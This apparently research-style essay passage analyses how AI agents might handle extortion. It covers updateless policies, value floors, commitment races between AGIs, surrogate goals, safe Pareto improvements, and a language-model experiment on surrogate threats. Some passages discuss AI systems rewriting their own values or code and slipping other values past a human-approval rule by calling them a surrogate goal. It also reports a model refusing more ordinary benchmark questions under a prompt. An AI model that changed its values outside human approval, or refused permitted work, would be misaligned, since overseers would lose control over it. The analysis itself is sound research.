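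An updateless target would rather pay this threatener than refuse, because refusing affects nothing that the scanner can see. It would rather adopt the floor than do either. A change of values is therefore part of the best policy, as it was with Miller and colleagues' villain who wanted the values themselves to change. Policy Fairness rules out both cases, because in each one two agents that behave alike are treated differently. Demski and colleagues say that some assumption of this kind is necessary, since a world could punish agents simply for staying the same.

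Human extortionists sometimes work like the scanner. A kidnapper may choose a child whose parents are rich and devoted without knowing whether they have resolved never to pay a ransom. Their resolve protects the child only if the kidnapper learns of it.

However, a threatener with a crude model has an incentive to improve it. It loses 10 and gains nothing each time it threatens a target that refuses, so if it often meets such targets, it should start trying to predict behaviour. That may be much harder than reading a utility function, especially one written explicitly in the target's code. Changing the agent's values is therefore most useful against threateners that can read values but cannot predict policies. It has no advantage against threateners that can do neither, and an updateless agent does not need it against those that can do both.

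### Which demands should the policy refuse?

A rule of refusing all threats would need a definition of a threat, and Miller and colleagues show how hard that is to give with their examples of the bargainer and the barista. They also expected the choice between causal, evidential and functional decision theory to matter for blackmail, but chose not to pursue it.

An agent that compares whole policies doesn't need the definition of extortion. For each kind of demand, it considers what the other party would have done if they had expected a refusal. An extortionist would have made no threat, so refusing is the better policy. The barista charges everyone $3.95 for a coffee and gives nothing to people who won't pay, so refusing would only leave the agent without coffee.

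In the bargainer's case, the best policy depends on how he decides what to demand. Suppose he demands $80 of the $100 only from people who he thinks will accept $20, and otherwise settles for an even split. A policy of refusing is then worth $50 and a policy of accepting is worth $20. But if he demands $80 from everyone, refusing is worth nothing and the agent should take the $20.

The comparison also covers demands that involve no threat. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, an AI system has invested in a company with a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the system $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the system perfectly, finds out whether there will be a scandal. He asks the system for $100 million and explains that he sent the message because either there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and the system will not pay. He will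 not cause any harm, so a rule against threats would not cover him. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. A system with a policy of paying loses $100.2 million on average, while one with a policy of refusing loses $0.6 million.

The agent must now estimate what someone would have done in circumstances that never arose, which is difficult. A bargainer who demands $80 will say that he treats everyone the same way, but an extortionist has reason to say so too. An agent that can inspect the other party's code may be able to check whether the claim is true. An agent without such evidence will sometimes pay an extortionist and sometimes lose a reasonable deal.

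### Races to commit

So far the threatener has responded to the target's policy, but it can choose a policy too. Suppose it decides to threaten everyone, whatever it predicts. Refusing no longer prevents the threat, so paying 400 is better than refusing according to U. But paying threateners that cannot be deterred encourages others to become like them. If the target refuses and is threatened anyway, the threatener loses 10 and the target loses 500 on average with each threat. Neither functional nor updateless decision theory settles whether the target or the threatener should give way.

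In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about consequences are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in, and give in to anyone who has credibly committed to a threat. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw away the steering wheel wins. If both do so at once, they crash. The outcome depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, not on clock time, because an agent can only give in to a commitment it knows about.

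Kokotajlo thinks becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have an incentive to do it early, before they have thought carefully about what they are committing to. He once resolved to be updateless and is now glad he could not make the resolution binding.

In his main example, two AGIs each decide to resist bullies and punish them heavily, but they define bullying differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Many years later they meet, and their commitments lead them into all-out war.

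Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide, and B can use at most 50 of them while A can use them all. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two-thirds of the most that each could use. If A follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B follows the Nash solution, A demands 67 and B demands 50. Each considers its own demand fair and the other's bullying.

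Different beliefs can cause the same problem as different standards of fairness. Martín Soto points out in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that an updateless agent chooses its policy by its initial beliefs, so agents that start with different beliefs may choose incompatible policies. He has seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would start with beliefs that let them coordinate.

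The agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a simpler route to the same result. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done, so their demands are incompatible. Each AI could promise to withdraw its demand if the two conflicted, but it might worry that the other would exploit this by demanding more. Both may therefore prefer an unconditional commitment.

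The Center proposes that agents agree in advance to make conflict less harmful while bargaining exactly as they otherwise would. For example, they might each keep to their demands but agree not to use a doomsday device if negotiations fail. A surrogate goal is another arrangement of this kind. According to the agenda, the target can use one without broadly changing its preferences, by adopting a policy of giving in to threats against the surrogate exactly as often as it would have given in to the original threats.

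Kokotajlo is unsure how serious the problem is. Among people, concern for reputation usually prevents such conflicts. He expects it to restrain AGIs less, because they could make binding commitments by changing their code and might make threats so severe that reputation hardly mattered. Even if he is right, agents that only refuse to pay run a smaller risk than the AGIs in his example, which are also committed to punishing bullies. When two agents that only refuse to pay meet, neither makes a threat that it expects the other to refuse, and neither has to start a war over what the other considers fair.

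The target still has to commit first if it changes its values, because a floor on those values cannot deter a threatener that committed before learning about the floor.

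## Should an agent change its values or commit to refuse?

Neither a floor nor a policy of refusing deters threateners who commit themselves first or who threaten everyone, so the choice between the two defences depends partly on how common such threateners are. Let e now be the share of threateners who make their threat whatever they predict the target will do. We also count threateners who misjudge the target in e, because they have the same effect.

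### Refusal and floors in numbers

A target that keeps U and refuses every threat still buys insurance for 2. With probability te, it meets a threatener it cannot deter. It refuses, the threatener follows through half the time, and the target loses 500 on average. Its total expected loss is 2 + 500te.

A target with a floor just over 200 also keeps its insurance, but it pays up to 100 to anyone who threatens it, so it loses 2 + 100t. Refusing is better when 500te is less than 100t, that is, when e is below 20%. This threshold doesn't depend on t, because the two targets do equally well when nobody threatens them.

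With a shallower floor, the target prefers to refuse under its own values. A threatener facing a floor of 20 could just break even, so suppose the floor is at 15. The target then pays at most 7.5, and the threatener loses at least 2.5 by making the threat. The target also stops buying insurance, so it loses 10 on average to accidents. If a threatener it cannot deter demands 400, it refuses and loses another 500 on average. Its expected loss is 10 + 500te, which is always 8 more than if it refused with U intact.

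This assumes that the threatener destroys all 1,000 units. Armstrong expected threateners to stop at the floor, because going further adds no pressure. If the threatener scales its threat down to 15 units, the target loses about 7.5 whether it pays or refuses, and its total loss falls to 10 + 7.5te. The floor then does better than refusal once te exceeds about 1.6%. The table shows the expected losses, judged by U, when t is 20%.

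| Share of threateners nobody can deter (e) | Refuse, keeping U | Floor just over 200 | Floor of 15, full harm | Floor of 15, harm scaled down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 22 | 10 | 10 |
| 5% | 7 | 22 | 15 | 10.1 |
| 20% | 22 | 22 | 30 | 10.3 |
| 50% | 52 | 22 | 60 | 10.8 |

The last column is the least likely to hold, though it looks attractive. A threatener will scale down its threat only if it knows about the floor and destroying more uses up resources. One that committed before learning anything about the target can't adjust the harm to the floor. One that threatens everyone to build a reputation may want to destroy all 1,000 units to intimidate its next victim.

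The comparison also uses the same e for both defences, although some threateners may be able to read an agent's values but not predict its policies. Suppose a share e of threateners ignores the refusal policy and a smaller share, f, ignores the floor. The floor of 15 then beats refusal if e exceeds f by more than 8 percentage points when t is 20%, or by more than 32 points when t is 5%. When t is below 1.6%, no gap is large enough.

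### What the numbers leave out

Unlike a target with a floor, a target that refuses threats has to recognise them, or at least estimate what the other party would have done if it had expected a refusal. The refuser's advantage over a floor of 15 is only 8, so it disappears if the refuser mistakenly turns down honest offers worth more than 8 on average.

An agent that commits to refuse must also convince threateners that it will refuse even when doing so looks bad by its own values, while an agent with a floor must convince them that its values are real, that they will last and that nobody else will pay on its behalf.

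Agents could prove either claim more easily if they could inspect each other's code. But this transparency might also help threateners by making aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out. If transparency raised e from 5% to 20%, the refuser's expected loss in the table would rise from 7 to 22.

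The most serious omission is that the example contains only one accident, and a mild one. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would destroy 100,000 units, and the target can prevent it by giving up 5 units. By U, prevention is worth 100. A target with a floor of 15 values it at 0.015, and one with a floor just over 200 values it at 0.2, so neither would prevent the disaster. The target would do so only with a floor deeper than 5,000, which would not deter a threat to destroy 1,000 units.

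With this second danger, the refuser loses 7 + 500te, and the target with a floor of 15 loses at least 110. Even if threateners scaled down their threats, the floor would be better only if te exceeded 21%, which would require that threats be frequent and that most or all of the people making them be impossible to deter. An agent responsible for anything that could suffer a real catastrophe therefore has a strong reason to prefer refusal, if it can make its refusal believable.

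### A third option: surrogate goals

A surrogate goal changes the agent's values without making it care less about anything that matters. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann published it and coined the term in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

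In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice, who wants to stay alive, comes to care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. If Bob believes this, he can threaten to make such a sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

Baumann admits that Alice may still give up her money to prevent the sphere, which could make Bob more powerful. In the running example, suppose four threateners in five demand 400, which the target pays, and the fifth demands 600, which it refuses. With no defence, the target loses 2 + 420t. If every threatener switches to spheres, refusing no longer harms the target, and it loses 2 + 320t. When t is 20%, the switch reduces the loss from 86 to 66, which is still much more than a target loses with a floor just over 200.

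The surrogate goal is more useful combined with another defence, as Baumann also suggests. If a target that refuses all threats adopts a surrogate goal, and a share s of the threateners it cannot deter aim at the surrogate, it loses 2 + 500te(1 − s). With t and e both at 20% and s at 75%, the loss falls from 22 to 7. Baumann adds that a surrogate goal adopted first could also deflect any punishment for committing to refuse. But s may be low, because a threatener that committed itself before learning about the target doesn't know about the surrogate. Threateners may not scale down their threats for the same reason.

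### Baumann's conditions

A surrogate goal should not affect what the agent does when nobody is threatening it. Platinum spheres of that size almost never occur naturally, so Alice can ignore them in ordinary life. Baumann prefers a dormant goal, which makes Alice care about spheres only if someone creates them to carry out a threat. Alice must then tell threats from trade, which he considers quite difficult. The dormant version therefore shares one of the main weaknesses of refusal.

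The surrogate goal should also be unrelated to the original goals. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murders, a death threat would target both goals. Even with an unrelated surrogate, Bob might threaten both to kill her and to make the sphere. Baumann therefore suggests that Alice's dislike of spheres should grow without limit as they get larger, so that Bob can raise the stakes by threatening a larger sphere without also threatening her life.

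This is the opposite of adopting a floor, and it again lets threateners make up for low credibility with larger threats. The target could avoid this by placing a deep floor under all its losses, real and surrogate.

Threateners must also believe that Alice has the surrogate goal. If Bob doubts it, he will threaten her life and she will respond as she would have before, so the change at least makes nothing worse. But after the change, Alice has a reason to hide her new goal, since nobody can threaten spheres without knowing that she minds them. Baumann concludes that it is easier to announce the change before making it. He also suggests that developers could build surrogate goals into AI systems from the start, or that a threatener might be able to verify the goal by simulating the system.

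This condition conflicts with the requirement that the goal not affect ordinary behaviour. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that observers learn what an agent values largely by watching what it does. Alice avoids death every day, but she never does anything about spheres. She could prove that she cares by spending some resources on preventing them, but that would be a waste by her original values.

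Finally, threats against the surrogate goal should be about as attractive to the threatener as threats against the original goal. If platinum becomes much cheaper, Alice will face more threats than before, and if other industries use it all up, Bob will go back to threatening her life. A threat to kill Alice also puts pressure on her relatives. If each of them has a different surrogate goal, a threat to make a platinum sphere puts pressure only on Alice, so Bob might prefer to threaten her life.

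Yudkowsky objects that an agent with a surrogate goal would not keep it. Once Alice really cares about spheres, her surrogate goal, she has the same reason to protect them from threats as she had to protect her life, so she may adopt another surrogate for the spheres. She may also want to stop caring about them so that nobody can use them to threaten her. Baumann replies that she could also come to value keeping her new utility function, but he admits that it is unclear how to implement this and that preventing all further changes might block useful ones. An updateless agent avoids the problem because it can treat the surrogate as part of its policy without changing its values.

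### When the threatener knows more than the target

The running example assumes that the threatener follows through half the time. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, gives a possible reason. The threatener carries out the threat only if it would gain from doing so, perhaps in reputation, and only the threatener knows whether it would.

If the target has a surrogate goal, the threatener gets one private payoff from harming the original goal and another from harming the surrogate, and it threatens whichever goal gives it the higher payoff. Suppose the threatener carries out its threat in a proportion p of encounters, causing harm T. The surrogate then saves the target an average of p × T × P(the surrogate threat is better for the threatener) per encounter.

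The target can persuade more threateners to switch by choosing a surrogate that is easier to threaten, but this strengthens the threatener's bargaining position. Baumann models this with the Nash bargaining solution and finds that the target concedes an extra α/2 for every unit by which the surrogate threat is better for the threatener, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is.

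In his example, both private payoffs are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The table uses his formulas with that standard deviation set to 10 units and α set to 0.5.

| Average advantage to the threatener of using the surrogate | Share of threateners who use it | Extra amount the target concedes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 76% | 3.0 |
| 20 | 92% | 5.1 |
| 30 | 98% | 7.5 |

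Suppose threateners carry out a tenth of their threats, each of which would destroy 1,000 units. Making the surrogate 20 units easier to threaten raises the saving from 50 to 92, while the extra concession grows by less than 4, so the change is well worthwhile. If they carry out only one threat in 200, the saving rises from 2.5 to 4.6, which is too little to cover the increase in the concession.

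Baumann concludes that the target cannot make the bargaining loss arbitrarily small and still be confident that threateners will use the surrogate. If both sides knew everything about each other's payoffs, a tiny concession would be enough. He thinks the surrogate may still be worthwhile when the potential harm is very large. He acknowledges that the right starting point for the bargaining model is debatable, so the exact figures matter less than the existence of a trade-off.

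### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies how people who send representatives to bargain for them could change their instructions so that everyone does at least as well as under the original ones, however the representatives bargain. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, and a surrogate goal is a special case.

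*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken. Two drivers can each dare or swerve. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. Swerving is always better for the second driver than conceding, so conceding never happens by default.

Before playing, the drivers agree to each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and reveal their answers at the same time. They also bind themselves to particular actions and payments for each pair of answers.

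| Written answers | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement | What the drivers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| First dares, second swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

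Under the agreement, each payoff is half the original plus 2.5. Rescaling utilities this way never changes a choice, so the drivers should write down whatever they would have done in the original game. Neither is ever worse off, and they do not have to agree on who would have won. Without such an agreement, each might reject any compromise, expecting the other to swerve.

An agreement like this requires both sides to bind themselves. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study promises that the other side can check only after the game. A surrogate goal requires less cooperation, since the target can adopt one by itself and leave the threatener to decide whether to aim threats at it.

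Agents can also reduce the damage from failed bargaining without changing their values. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that make their usual demands but renegotiate if these conflict, switching to an outcome better for both. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that under this proposal, no agent ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. In the running example, a target that refused a demand for 400 would lose at most 400, instead of risking 1,000.

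A safe Pareto improvement is safe only relative to a default way of bargaining. A target that would by default pay 400 is no worse off with a surrogate goal, but this doesn't show that it should adopt one instead of refusing to pay. Oesterheld has raised this gap himself, and the Center treats it as an open problem.

### Would a protected target become more stubborn?

The main objection to surrogate goals is that they remove the reason for giving in. If every threatener now threatens to make spheres, refusing a demand for 400 has no drawback by U, because a sphere harms nobody. Anyone who gave an AI system this surrogate goal but still judges by U would therefore want the system to refuse more often. But the threatener would lose 10 with each refused threat, so a threatener that foresaw the refusals would threaten real units again. If the system had by then become more stubborn about all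 threats, the threatener would destroy 1,000 real units half the time.

This can happen without anyone planning it. If owners use many AI systems and keep those that lose least, the stubborn ones will gradually become more common.

One reply is that the target should commit to refusing threats against the surrogate exactly as often as it would have refused threats against the original goal if surrogate goals did not exist. Threateners should switch to the surrogate only if they believe the commitment. But it is hard to tell what the target would have done without surrogate goals, and an owner could make a system more likely to refuse without leaving evidence.

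Another reply is that the objection depends on who makes the decisions after the change. An agent that rewrites its own values will judge every later demand by the new ones, so it won't want to refuse more often. Owners who keep their old values while their systems bargain for them will still be tempted to refuse more often. An owner could reduce this temptation by handing the whole dispute to a negotiator who is paid according to the surrogate goal, so that the owner's requests to be tougher would have no effect.

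The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that other parties will accept a safe Pareto improvement only if it does not encourage higher demands, and it considers two versions of this condition. An agent's demands might have to be the same whether or not the other side takes part. More strictly, they might also have to be independent of what the agent expected the other side to do. Timing would matter under the stricter version, because an agent that adopts its surrogate goal before deciding what to demand has something to lose in that decision, a risk it avoids by settling its demands first.

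Surrogate goals can clearly work in some settings, but people disagree about how many. The objection seems strong for companies that repeatedly deploy AI systems and compare their results. It is weaker for a single agent that rewrites itself once, although Yudkowsky's objection that such an agent would go on to change its surrogate still needs an answer.

Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. The Center gives the example of a rule that an AI system must never change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give that approval, the rule would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any humans. The exception would need careful wording, because a system might otherwise adopt other values by describing them as a surrogate goal.

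### An experiment with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report the first experiments on surrogate goals that they know of. They tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to a threat to spend the same amount on harming the user.

They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and then reviewed and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore.

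The models' default behaviour made the test harder to design. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats, so there was no such behaviour to copy. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore wrote long instructions telling the models when giving in was sensible, and sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often each model gave in.

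They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones. They trained it on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32.
- A three-step procedure asked a model whether the text contained a surrogate threat, asked it in a new conversation to rewrite that threat as an ordinary one, and asked it in a third conversation to respond to the rewritten version.
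- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The main measure was the squared difference between a model's probability of giving in to the surrogate threat after the change and its probability of giving in to the ordinary threat before it. A value of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning came closest to the original behaviour, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same for all the models. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, which left usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

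Fine-tuning on a model's own earlier answers worked better than fine-tuning on answers from the stronger GPT-4. The earlier answers responded to ordinary threats and never mentioned surrogate goals. The model learned to respond to threats to burn money as it would to threats of rumours or lawsuits, without being told why.

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure barely changed how models responded to ordinary threats, but the prompt changed their responses considerably. Oesterheld and colleagues also used 1,216 scenarios without threats, such as accidental fires and art performances in which someone burns banknotes, to check whether models had started to care about burning money in general. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices in these scenarios by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points. The prompt changed them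 by a little over 5 points when models could reason before answering and by more than 10 when they could not.

With the prompt, Claude 3 Opus also did much worse on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4, which is similarly capable, was unaffected. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on these tests. Overall, Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure.

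These results show that developers can get models, at least those from 2023 and early 2024, to respond correctly to a clearly described surrogate threat with few side effects. But every scenario had an obvious ordinary equivalent and only two possible answers. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the task would be much harder if the target could fight back in other ways, such as by running positive advertisements to counter negative ones, because the equivalent response to burning money is unclear.

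The experiment did not include a threatener who could choose between the two threats, so it does not show that real threateners would switch to the surrogate or believe in it. It also did not test whether owners would make their models more stubborn once carrying out a threat could no longer hurt them.

The study also does not test whether an agent would adopt a surrogate goal on its own or keep it when free to change itself. The researchers chose the goal, and none of the models could alter its own training or instructions. In the three-step procedure, the model that decides whether to give in sees only an ordinary threat and never learns that a surrogate goal exists. The code around the model deflects the threat, so the defence lasts only as long as whoever controls that code leaves it in place.
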